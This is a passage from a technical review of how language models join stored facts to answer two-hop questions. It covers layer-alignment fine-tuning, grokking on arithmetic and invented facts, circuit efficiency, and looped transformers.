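The gains are still small compared with what the scan recovered. LRSD with $\lambda = 1$ achieved a little over a fifth of the best patch's improvement in the Qwen models and less than a tenth in the Llama models. The two sets of scores differ slightly in how they count repeated questions and epochs, but this can't explain such a large gap. Either most of the recoverable answers need a different pair of layers for each question, or the scan found many of them by chance.

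### What the pilot runs suggest

Dai and colleagues tried other layers and positions on Qwen2.5-3B, with $\lambda = 1$. Plain fine-tuning scored 10.2% in these runs.

| Change during training | Two-hop accuracy | Recall | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 pulled towards layer 27 | 18.7 | 97.8 | 3 |
| Layer 9 pulled towards layer 27 | 13.6 | 96.2 | 1 |
| Layer 11 pulled towards layer 18 | 15.3 | 95.4 | 5 |
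| Layer 18 pulled towards layer 11 | 15.9 | 94.3 | 4 |
| Layer 18 pulled towards layer 9 | 1.7 | 26.1 | 1 |
| Layer 25 pulled towards layer 32 | 11.7 | 98.8 | 5 |
| Layer 11 pulled towards layer 18, at the tokens before the name | 10.1 | 99.4 | 5 |

In control experiments, the loss had no effect when applied to the tokens just before the entity's name, and little effect when applied between two late layers. Its benefit therefore depends on which tokens and layers it is applied to.

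The two runs that link layers 11 and 18 fit the hypothesis less well. Making the higher layer's state more like the lower one's worked as well as the reverse. If the benefit came from bringing knowledge down from a late storage layer, the direction should matter. Perhaps early states also contain what the middle layers need, as Dai and colleagues infer from the scan. Or it may help to give an entity a similar state at different depths, so that what the model learned to do with it at one depth also works at another. Models that reuse the same layers have to do this too.

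Another measurement leaves the same question open. Dai and colleagues checked how far apart the two states were on two-hop questions, which were not in the training data. Before training, the loss on these states was between 0.34 and 0.71, depending on the model, and LRSD with $\lambda = 1$ reduced it to about 0.001. The difference between the two states is what the layers between them add. After training, this difference is only about 3% as long as the whole state, since $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.03$.

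That could mean that the middle state already contains what the later layers used to contribute, or that the middle state has become much longer. Each layer normalises its input, so its contribution doesn't grow in proportion to the state, and the same contribution is relatively smaller when the state is longer. Comparing the lengths of the states before and after training would show which happened.

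### An independent test and other remedies

Shi tested LRSD with its released settings and did not reproduce the gain. On the 213 two-hop questions about changed facts, LRSD scored 23% in Qwen2.5-7B, 11% in Llama 3 8B and 25% in Qwen3-8B, while plain fine-tuning scored 30% in all three. Only in Llama is the gap between the two methods clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

LRSD also did a lot of damage to other knowledge in this test. After the edit, the models still answered correctly on 55%, 7% and 47% of the unrelated facts they had known before, compared with 83%, 65% and 75% after plain fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues measured recall only for the new facts, so their results would not have revealed such damage in their own models.

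Shi didn't replicate the experiment exactly, training a separate LoRA on each changed fact, whereas Dai and colleagues trained one on 1,000 new facts together. Training on a single fact does less to stop the extra loss from distorting the model, because the data contain no other entities whose answers would get worse. The changed facts also had to replace older ones. LRSD may therefore work for the task it was designed for, but the published evidence for that comes from four small models and one set of biomedical facts.

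Other researchers have tried to avoid the layer problem by storing a fact several times. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) extends Meng and colleagues' editing method, which changes one feed-forward matrix, by writing the same fact into several layers between the 5th and the 20th. One copy can then serve as the first hop and another as the second. In the paper's example, the fact that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building must come before the false fact that it is in Spain. The paper notes that putting the hops in the correct order doesn't guarantee the right answer, much as Balesni and colleagues found.

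One could also keep the patches and use them when the model answers. *Hopping Too Late* presents back-patching as a means of analysis, because a practical method would have to choose the layers without knowing the answer, and the paper predicts that chain of thought would work far better. *Auto-Patching* (2025) addresses the choice by training a classifier that predicts, from a hidden state, whether to patch it. It improved LLaMA 2's answers to two-hop questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Such a classifier could also test the misalignment hypothesis on newly learned facts, since it would have to find the useful states without searching for the right answer.

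## Grokking, and what it shows about joining facts

Patching and added losses can make a model use facts it has already memorised. In grokking, a model begins to generalise simply because training continues on the same data. Researchers first studied this in small networks that learn arithmetic, where they could work out what the network computes. They later found it in transformers that learn to answer two-hop questions.

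### Grokking on arithmetic tables

Power, Burda and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained two-layer transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, where only the numbers 0 to 96 exist and results wrap around. Each number was a separate token, so the network had no information about its size or neighbours. It had to fill in the missing entries of a table from the ones in its training data.

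In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of these entries right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after almost 1 million.

The researchers chose this run's settings to make the delay especially long. They left out weight decay, which in their other tests more than halved the amount of data the network needed. The delay also depended on how much of the table the network trained on. When the training data held 25% to 30% of a table of permutations, each 1% decrease in data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training entries and on the missing entries rose together. For a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95%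 of the table.

### A circuit that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It fitted these pairs quickly but generalised to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

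The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as the sum wraps around at 113. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of the two angles. The attention and feed-forward parts combine them into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, and the output matrices give each possible answer $c$ the score

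$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one can't separate the right answer clearly from all the wrong ones. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At the other four frequencies, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five have equal weight, the wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

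There is good causal evidence that the network adds this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's output scores with the formula also lowered the test loss.

Because the researchers knew the circuit, they could follow its growth. At each point in training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation circuit, and finally lost the memorised answers through weight decay. Accuracy jumped during this last phase, after the general circuit had formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes grokking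 as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

### Why training replaces memorised answers

A network that already answers every training question correctly might be expected to stop changing. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why it doesn't. With weight decay, training minimises a sum of two terms,

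$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answers, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. The network can lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ by becoming more confident in the right answers, but this usually takes larger weights, which raise the other term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorised answers, training can still lower the total loss by strengthening the circuit and weakening the memorised answers.

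On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than a memorising one but takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that was right everywhere and one that was right only on the training data. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the answer. The simulated network generalised late when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. It never generalised when the general table was less efficient, and it generalised without delay when both tables were learned equally quickly.

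Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. Memorising requires storing another answer for each new training example, whereas the rotation circuit already gets the new example right. There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this in one-layer transformers. As the dataset grew, networks that had to memorise random answers needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that had learned the general circuit did not.

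They also used the account to predict an effect that nobody had reported before, which they call ungrokking. They took a network that had fully learned addition modulo 113 and continued training it on only a small part of the same table. If that part was below a threshold size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to almost zero. As predicted, the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. When they trained 200 networks from scratch on parts near the threshold size, at least 6 generalised late and only partly.

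These results are strong evidence for the account in networks trained with weight decay. But the account can't fully explain the most famous example, because Power and colleagues didn't use weight decay there. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training data with weights well above the range in which it generalises, so if it starts with very large weights, it will fit the data first and generalise only once the weights have shrunk. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider the result compatible with their own account, since large initial weights could be one reason a general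 circuit is slow to learn, though they expect the delay in arithmetic to have a different cause.

### Model size and weight decay

Two studies from 2026 show how much the delay depends on the size of the network and the strength of weight decay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of a division table modulo a prime number. For each size, they measured how long the model took to generalise and how long a model of the same size took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information.

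As the models grew, the time to memorise fell more steeply than the time to generalise. Small models learned the rule before they could have memorised the answers, so they generalised without delay. Only models above a certain size memorised first and grokked later. Some of the models that generalised immediately had enough capacity to store all the training answers, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the difference.

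The model size at which the two times cross was a good predictor of the size at which grokking begins. Across ten primes, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, although the predictions were typically 48% too high. Curves fitted to the data predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found a few exceptions up to 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. They studied only modular arithmetic, and their results for deeper models were inconclusive.

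In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied the strength of weight decay in a four-layer feed-forward network learning addition modulo 97, with three runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Result | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Memorised, but never generalised in 400,000 steps | – |
| 0.0001 | Generalised in all three runs | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | Generalised in all three runs | 45,333 |
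| 0.001 | Generalised in all three runs | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | Did not memorise the training data | – |

More weight decay shortens the delay, but only up to a point. Doubling the best value stopped the network from learning at all. The results for transformers are less clear. Manir and Rupa report that a weight decay of 5.0 was best, with an average delay of 24,000 steps in three runs. But in a later test with five runs, the average was 50,800 steps, the same as in an earlier test with a weight decay of 1.0.

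They also recorded the size of the weights when the networks generalised. In five networks of the same width, the root-mean-square weight was between 0.016 and 0.025, even though the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, but the researchers ran each configuration only once.

### Two-hop questions from invented facts

Wang and colleagues looked for grokking on questions that join two facts. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts, using 200 relations. All 40,000 of these atomic facts appeared in the training data. The researchers marked 38,000 of them (95%) as in-distribution and the remaining 2,000 as out-of-distribution.

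The training data also contained inferred facts, which are the answers to two-hop questions, but only ones that join two in-distribution facts. Wang and colleagues held out some of these inferred facts for an in-distribution test, where the model had to join two facts it had already used in other two-hop examples. In a harder test, it had to join two out-of-distribution facts, which it had learned only as single facts.

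The model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch. In the main run, the training data contained 7.2 inferred facts for every in-distribution atomic fact. The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, or about 23 passes through the data, with over 99% accuracy on both atomic and inferred facts. Until then, its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes.

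The model did not improve on the out-of-distribution questions even after 2 million steps, although it had memorised all the individual facts in them near the start of training.

The pattern held in larger models, which needed fewer steps. It also held when each entity had a two-token name and many entities shared a first or last name, although generalisation on in-distribution questions came later.

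### What changes inside the model

To find out what the model learns during the delay, Wang and colleagues examined another training run, with 9.0 inferred facts per in-distribution atomic fact. Each question had three tokens, which in the earlier example would be "Barack", "wife" and "born". They ran the model on a question with one token replaced, such as a different relation in place of "wife", then copied hidden states from that pass into a pass on the original question and checked whether the answer changed.

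After grokking, the model answers in the following way:

1. In layers 1 to 5, it looks up Barack's wife at the token "wife". The state there after layer 5 represents Michelle.
2. Over the same layers, the state at "born" keeps the relation for later use.
3. In layers 6 to 8, the model brings the two together at "born" and looks up 1964.

The link from the state for Michelle to the answer was very weak when the model had just fitted its training data, and it grew much stronger during grokking. The relation "born" also became easier to read with the logit lens at layer 5, but Michelle was readable at "wife" from the start. Wang and colleagues infer that the model builds the second lookup during grokking. Before that, it mostly memorises which answer goes with which three tokens, without using the state for Michelle.

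Michelle probably appears early because of the format of the questions. A single-fact question consists of the tokens "Barack" and "wife", and the model has to answer "Michelle" at "wife". A token's state can't depend on later tokens, so the state at "wife" is the same when "born" follows. Learning the single fact therefore also gives the model the first lookup of the two-hop question. This doesn't happen in ordinary questions such as those of Balesni and colleagues, where the model has to produce "Hay" only after the end of a complete question about Russ's spouse. The experiment therefore lacks part of what makes two-hop questions hard in natural language.

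### Counting the facts each solution has to store

Wang and colleagues explain the transition by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a rough measure of how large the weights have to be. A model that memorises everything has to store the 40,000 atomic facts and each inferred fact in the training data:

$$40{,}000 + 7.2 \times 38{,}000 = 313{,}600.$$

The general circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts in the lower layers. The upper layers also need a copy of every fact that serves as a second hop. There are at most 40,000 of these copies, so the total is at most 80,000, about a quarter of what memorising requires. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay then gradually favours the general circuit.

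The same calculation shows why the ratio of inferred to atomic facts should matter. The last column of the table gives the share of all possible in-distribution two-hop questions that each ratio represents. There are about 722,000 such questions, since each of the 38,000 facts leads to an entity with about 19 in-distribution facts of its own.

| Inferred facts per in-distribution atomic fact | Facts stored by memorising | Facts stored by the general circuit | Share of possible questions in training |
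|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 245,200 | at most 80,000 | 28% |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | at most 80,000 | 38% |
| 9.0 | 382,000 | at most 80,000 | 47% |
| 12.6 | 518,800 | at most 80,000 | 66% |
| 18.0 | 724,000 | at most 80,000 | 95% |

The models generalised faster at higher ratios. At a ratio of 18.0, accuracy on unseen questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data, so there was no grokking in the usual sense.

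Adding more entities doesn't change the comparison. With 4,000 entities and a ratio of 7.2, memorising would require storing 627,200 facts, while the general circuit would require at most 160,000, still about a quarter as many. Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities at a fixed ratio of 9.0 and found that the delay hardly changed when measured in passes through the data. They conclude that grokking depends on the distribution of the training data, not its size.

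This is compatible with the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues, despite appearances, because the two tasks differ in what the general circuit has to store. Rotation works for any pair of numbers, so more examples add to what a memorising circuit has to store but not to what the general circuit does. In the two-hop task, new entities bring new atomic facts, which the general circuit also has to store. In both tasks, grokking depends on how much more the memorising circuit has to store than the general one.

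The experiments don't show that the ratio itself sets the speed. Every entity had 20 facts, so a higher ratio also meant that the training data covered a larger share of the possible questions. Power and colleagues had found that this share matters for arithmetic tables. An experiment could separate the two by changing the number of facts per entity while keeping the ratio fixed.

The count is also only a proxy, because some facts may take larger weights than others. But it led to the correct prediction that more weight decay would make the model generalise sooner. It also suggests why the ratio should be well above zero. If the training data contain only atomic facts, a second copy of them adds to the weights without replacing anything.

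### Why some facts never reach the upper layers

The need for a second copy also explains the failure on out-of-distribution questions. The model doesn't identify the bridge entity until about layer 5, so it can use a fact as a second hop only if that fact is stored in the upper layers. Training on two-hop examples favours copying in-distribution facts into those layers. The out-of-distribution facts never appear as a second hop in training, and the model can answer single-fact questions about them from the lower layers, so longer training creates no pressure to copy them.

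Wang and colleagues found that, on the out-of-distribution questions, the model's states after layer 5 contained the right bridge entity and the right second relation, just as they did on questions the model answered correctly. The first lookup had worked and the upper layers had the right input, but they apparently lacked the fact needed for the second lookup.

This agrees with the later finding by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that only the second fact needs to have appeared in two-hop examples. A model whose lower and upper layers share weights doesn't need a second copy. Wang and colleagues found that such a model could learn to answer out-of-distribution questions, though slowly.

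### Measuring how much a model stores

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) tests the two-copy explanation without looking inside the model. It relies on an earlier finding that a fully trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. If a model has to store every fact twice, it should need about twice as many parameters to learn the same facts.

The researchers trained small transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about invented people, each of whom had 17 relations to other people and four properties, such as a birth city. Specifying one of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits, so a person's 17 relations contain about 170 bits. A model would have to store these 170 bits only once if it could use the same set of facts for both hops of a two-relation question, but would have to store about 340 bits if it kept a separate set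 for each hop. Memorising the answer to every two-relation question would take about 2,900 bits per person.

When the models answered two-hop questions directly, the results fitted the idea that they store two copies of the facts better than either alternative. With chain of thought, the results were close to what a single copy would give, since the model can then use the same stored facts for both lookups.

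The researchers also kept different parts of two-hop questions out of training, but still included every fact as a single-fact question. The models that answered directly generalised only if both facts had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions. As Wang and colleagues had also found, these models could not use a fact as the second hop if it had never been a second hop in training.

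The model also failed with facts that had never served as a first hop. The question format may explain why this result is stricter than that of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning*, the model trained only on the answers, which followed full English questions. Learning that Bob's mother is Mary therefore didn't require it to represent Mary at the word "mother", whereas the three-token format of Wang and colleagues did.

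The capacity measurements are not conclusive. On single-fact questions, the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2. If 1.6 is their limit, they should not be able to store the nearly 2 bits estimated for two copies. Results were also less consistent for 12-layer models than for four-layer ones. Still, the measurements fit two copies much better than one copy or memorising every answer, and the tests on unseen questions independently support two copies.

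Linear classifiers did not support the explanation. They could read the bridge entity no better from models that had learned to join facts than from models that had only memorised them. But this may reflect a limitation of the method, since in the experiment of Wang and colleagues the bridge entity was readable even before the model used it. Being able or unable to read the bridge entity from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence either way.

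A more efficient solution won't always replace a memorised one. In one experiment, the researchers reduced the number of relations from 17 to four, which made each two-hop answer count 2.5 times as much in the total loss as each single fact. Some small models then used their capacity to memorise two-hop answers separately, learned little about the single facts and never generalised. The researchers think these models were trapped because, to make room for the single facts, they would first have had to get worse at the questions they had memorised.

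### Looking up two facts in parallel

If the second copy is the obstacle, a model should be able to join out-of-distribution facts when it doesn't have to look them up one after the other. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that compare two entities, such as whether one person is younger than another. They gave each of 1,000 entities a value between 1 and 20 for each of 20 attributes, and made 10% of these facts out-of-distribution. The model had to complete each comparison with "younger", "older" or "the same age".

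The model again generalised only long after it had fitted its training data. But this time it also learned to answer the out-of-distribution questions, in which neither person's age had appeared in a training comparison.

The circuit for comparisons explains why. The model looks up each person's age at that person's token in layers 1 to 5, then compares the two ages in the layers above. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so both can use the facts in the lower layers, where the model stores in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts alike. The upper layers only need a rule for comparing two numbers, which is the same for every pair of people.

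The changes during grokking also differ from those in the two-hop task. The two ages become readable at layer 5 only gradually, whereas Michelle was readable there from the start. The format may again be the reason for the difference. A single fact gives the entity before the attribute, but a comparison begins with the attribute. The state at a person's token is therefore new to the model, which has to learn to retrieve the age there.

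Dai and colleagues' intersection questions also let a model look up two facts in parallel, which may have contributed to the high scores on them.

Wang and colleagues then made the comparisons much harder by leaving out the single facts about the out-of-distribution entities. For these entities, the training data contained only some comparisons with others whose values the model knew. To compare two out-of-distribution entities, the model had to find known entities that linked them. It answered 99.3% of these questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, scored at most 37.3% with the relevant facts in the prompt, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

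The trained model had also inferred most of the missing values, although no training example gave them. For example, someone older than an 11-year-old and younger than a 13-year-old must be 12. The model had apparently combined the many comparisons involving each entity into a single fact about it, which it could then use in the same parallel circuit.

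## New facts taught to a model that has already grokked

A model that has grokked two-hop questions has built a circuit that joins facts from its training data. If this circuit is a general method for joining facts, it should also work on facts the model learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning grokked models on new facts. These models apply the same layers several times, so in principle they need to store each fact only once.

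### Models that reuse their layers

In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends the hidden states through a stack of layers and then feeds the result back into the same stack. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, write this as

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)}), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1,$$

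where $f_\theta$ is the stack, $h^{(0)}$ holds the embeddings of the input and $R$ is the number of passes. Four layers with $R = 2$ do about as much computation as eight ordinary layers, with half as many layer weights.

A looped model shouldn't need the second copy of each fact that an ordinary model has to store in its upper layers. To complete "Barack's wife is born in", it can find Michelle in the first pass and use the same layers in the second pass to find 1964.

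Kohli and colleagues tested this on invented facts with the same design as those of Wang, Yue and colleagues, leaving 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training examples. They trained a stack of four layers, passing the input through it 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. With one pass, the stack is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it never learned to join two of these out-of-distribution facts. An ordinary eight-layer model also failed. The four-layer stack learned to join them after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. The four-pass model also took fewer hours of training to learn this, although each pass adds computation.

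The model's accuracy improved in three stages. It first fitted its training data, then learned to answer unseen questions about in-distribution facts. It began to combine out-of-distribution facts only once it was answering nearly all of those questions correctly.

### Reaching the circuit with and without a long delay

He et al. found a similar sequence in another looped architecture trained on the same kind of invented facts. They used the logit lens to check whether the bridge entity was readable in the middle layers when the model answered questions about out-of-distribution facts.

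1. After about 100,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became consistently readable, but the model didn't yet use it reliably.
3. The model then learned to get from the bridge entity to the answer, and its accuracy became stable after 1 million steps.

They then added two-hop training examples that combined each out-of-distribution fact with an in-distribution one. Facts that served as a first hop in the test were given an in-distribution second hop, and facts that served as a second hop were given an in-distribution first hop. They left the test questions, which combine two out-of-distribution facts, out of the training data. The model now learned to answer them within 300,000 steps, and the bridge entity was readable in the middle layers for every correct answer. When they later taught both models new facts, this model did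 as well as the one that had grokked slowly.

He and colleagues argue that the model forms the circuit early, for the in-distribution facts, and that further training gradually brings the remaining facts into it. They conclude that grokking doesn't create a new way of reasoning.

This conclusion depends on their training data, which contained 18 two-hop examples for each in-distribution fact. At that ratio, Wang and colleagues' ordinary model also generalised to in-distribution questions without delay. With fewer two-hop examples, it grokked, and it built the second half of its circuit during the delay. So grokking can involve building the circuit as well as connecting facts to it. The added examples also turned out-of-distribution facts into in-distribution ones, so the faster run shows that more varied data helps, but not that the delay can be avoided with the same data.

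### Late generalisation without a readable bridge entity

In another run, He and colleagues added only the examples in which an out-of-distribution fact was the second hop. Accuracy on the test questions again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, so the model had grokked by the usual definition. But the logit lens did not show the right bridge entity in the middle layers, so the researchers call this "fake grokking".

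The name may be an overstatement. The model had never trained on these combinations of facts, and the right answer depends on the bridge entity that connects them. To answer accurately, the model therefore needs some information that identifies this entity, perhaps in a form the logit lens can't read. Fine-tuning provides better evidence of a real difference. This model memorised new facts individually but did not learn to combine them with old ones, whereas the models with a readable bridge entity could do so in some cases. He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding examples, because each run can take more than a million steps, so it is unclear what kinds of data produce this result.

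### Fine-tuning on 2,000 new facts

For the main test, He and colleagues wrote 2,000 new facts about entities and relations the models already knew. In the original data, each entity had facts for only 20 of the 200 relations, so they could pick an unused relation for an entity and assign it an answer. The fine-tuning data contained:

- the 2,000 new facts, as single facts only;
- 8,000 of the original in-distribution facts, to limit forgetting;
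- every two-hop question that these 8,000 facts could answer, or about 32,000 questions if the facts were a random sample.

Training therefore still included questions that joined old facts, but none that required joining a new one. If the model is taught that Barack's neighbour is Ann and has already learned when Ann was born, the new fact is the first hop in a question about when Barack's neighbour was born. If it is taught that Michelle's dentist is Ann, the new fact is the second hop in a question about who the dentist of Barack's wife is.

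When the new fact was the first hop, the models with a readable bridge entity often recovered that entity and then found the answer without further training on such questions. When the new fact was the second hop, they still recovered the bridge entity but failed to find the answer. He et al. report that the models needed either another period of grokking or much more fine-tuning data covering the new facts and their combinations.

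The success with first hops is partly due to the three-token format of the questions, as it was in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Learning that Barack's neighbour is Ann also teaches the model to represent Ann at the right place in the longer question. The model then needs only an old fact that it has often used as a second hop.

Looped models can extend their skill much more easily to longer chains of old facts. In a separate experiment with 200 entities and 2,000 facts, Kohli and colleagues gradually introduced questions with more hops. The model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn questions with up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. After it had learned 20 hops, as few as 50 training steps on 21-hop questions were enough for more than 90% accuracy. So the model had learned an operation it could repeat many times, as long as it had practised using the facts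 involved.

Kohli and colleagues had to rule out a shortcut to get this result. On an earlier dataset, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions. Patching showed that they relied mainly on the last few relations, which were often enough to guess the answer. The researchers then redesigned the facts so that each relation linked every entity to a different one, which makes the answer depend on the whole chain.

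### Why a shared copy may still be out of reach

A missing second copy of the new fact can't fully explain why He and colleagues' looped models failed. The models could recall the fact when asked directly, so it was in their weights, and every pass uses the same weights. They also recovered the bridge entity.

The layers may hold the new fact but receive an input that doesn't retrieve it, a problem Feng and colleagues had described for fine-tuned facts in general. When a model is fine-tuned on who Michelle's dentist is, it learns to find that fact from the embedding of "Michelle", where its first pass starts. In the two-hop question, the second pass has to find the fact from a hidden state produced by the first pass. Two-hop examples have trained the model to do this for old facts.

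If this is right, grokking did not make the two forms of Michelle fully interchangeable. Otherwise, the model could have used any fact about her in either form. Alternatively, fine-tuning might have disturbed an earlier match between the forms. Comparing them before and after fine-tuning would help to show which happened.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found direct evidence of such a mismatch in a looped model trained from scratch. They invented two separate sets of 500 entities that shared 50 relations. They trained the model on 5,000 single facts about each set, but on two-hop questions about only one set. After 3,000 epochs with two passes, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that set and 8.3% of questions about the other.

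On both sets, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass, but the cosine similarity between the hidden state and that entity's embedding was only 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. A state can produce the right word with near certainty and still differ greatly from the word's embedding, because the output depends only on the word's score relative to other words.

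Fu and colleagues then changed the state between the two passes without any further training. At the token of the first relation, they mixed the hidden state $h$ with the embedding of the word $\hat{b}$ that the state made most probable:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}(e_{\hat{b}}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ at about 0.5, accuracy on both sets was close to 100%.

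This is stronger evidence than Dai and colleagues' self-patching scan because the researchers don't need the right answer to choose a patch. The change always happens at the same place and depends only on the model's own output. The result shows that the model had stored the second fact where the second pass could reach it, and that the form of the bridge entity was the main obstacle. It also supports Balesni and colleagues' view that an entity's form as an output differs from its form as an input. The change does inside the model roughly what chain of thought does in text, turning the word the model would write into an input for the next lookup.

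The mismatch may work differently in the fine-tuned models of He and colleagues. In those models, the hidden state for the bridge entity was enough to retrieve old facts about that entity, but not new ones. Applying the same change to the fine-tuned models would test whether they fail on new second hops for the same reason.

Fu and colleagues also built the change into a new architecture. After each pass, it takes the words that the hidden state makes probable, blends their embeddings, and adds the blend to the state with a learned weight. They report near-perfect accuracy on invented facts after far fewer training steps. When pretrained on real text, models with this design also had lower loss and better benchmark scores than other looped models.

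### Why one looped model succeeded and another failed

Kohli and colleagues found that an unmodified looped model could learn to combine out-of-distribution facts, but the one Fu and colleagues trained mostly failed to do so. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Kohli and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Facts kept out of two-hop examples | 5%, about the same entities as the rest | 50%, about separate entities |
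| Two-hop training examples | 273,600 | 10,000 |
| Two-hop examples per in-distribution fact | 7.2 | 2 |
| Share of possible in-distribution questions in training | 38% | 20% |
| Epochs with two passes | about 7,000 | 3,000 |

Only 5% of facts were held out, so nearly every bridge entity in the test had already served as one in other training examples. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the entities in the second set had never had this role, so training had not directly rewarded the model for representing them in a form it could use between the two passes. The same was true of Hay, the bridge entity in Balesni and colleagues' test.

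The two-pass model of Kohli and colleagues also trained on far more examples, about 2.2 billion counting repeats, compared with 60 million for the other model. Fu and colleagues say that accuracy on unseen questions about the first set had levelled off at 71.1%. But grokking can follow a long period without visible progress, so their result doesn't establish that longer training would have failed.

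### Which examples a fact needs

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied which training examples an ordinary eight-layer transformer needs before it can use a fact as a second hop. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained the model from scratch on invented facts, but they tested the first and second hops separately. The model first memorised the training data, then generalised to unseen pairs of in-distribution facts. Much later, it could also use an out-of-distribution fact as the first hop if the second was in-distribution. It never succeeded when the second fact was out-of-distribution.

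To find out what was missing, one experiment removed certain facts from the second position in every two-hop training example but left them in the first. The model then failed on all test questions that used these facts as a second hop. It could still use them as a first hop, and its other answers were unaffected. Practice in joining other facts was not enough, and neither was practice in using the same fact as a first hop. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the earlier the model could answer new questions that used it that way.

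The model did not need to learn the single facts separately. When Ye and colleagues trained it only on two-hop questions, it still learned to answer new combinations of the same facts, although much later than when the training included single facts. Two-hop examples therefore taught the model something about the second hop that single facts alone could not.

The researchers also tested when the model becomes able to use its state for a bridge entity. In the earlier example, this would mean copying the state at "wife" from "Barack, wife, born" into the same position in an unrelated question that ends by asking for someone's employer. If the model then names Michelle's employer, it is treating the copied state as Michelle. Copying the state almost never had this effect while the model was only memorising, but it often did after generalisation had begun, especially in the middle layers.

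By contrast, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity after layer 5 even during memorisation, in 92.1% of cases when the first fact was in-distribution and 67.7% when it was out-of-distribution. By the last phase, both figures were above 99%. The model may therefore be unable to use a bridge entity that the logit lens can recover. He and colleagues found the same with new second hops.

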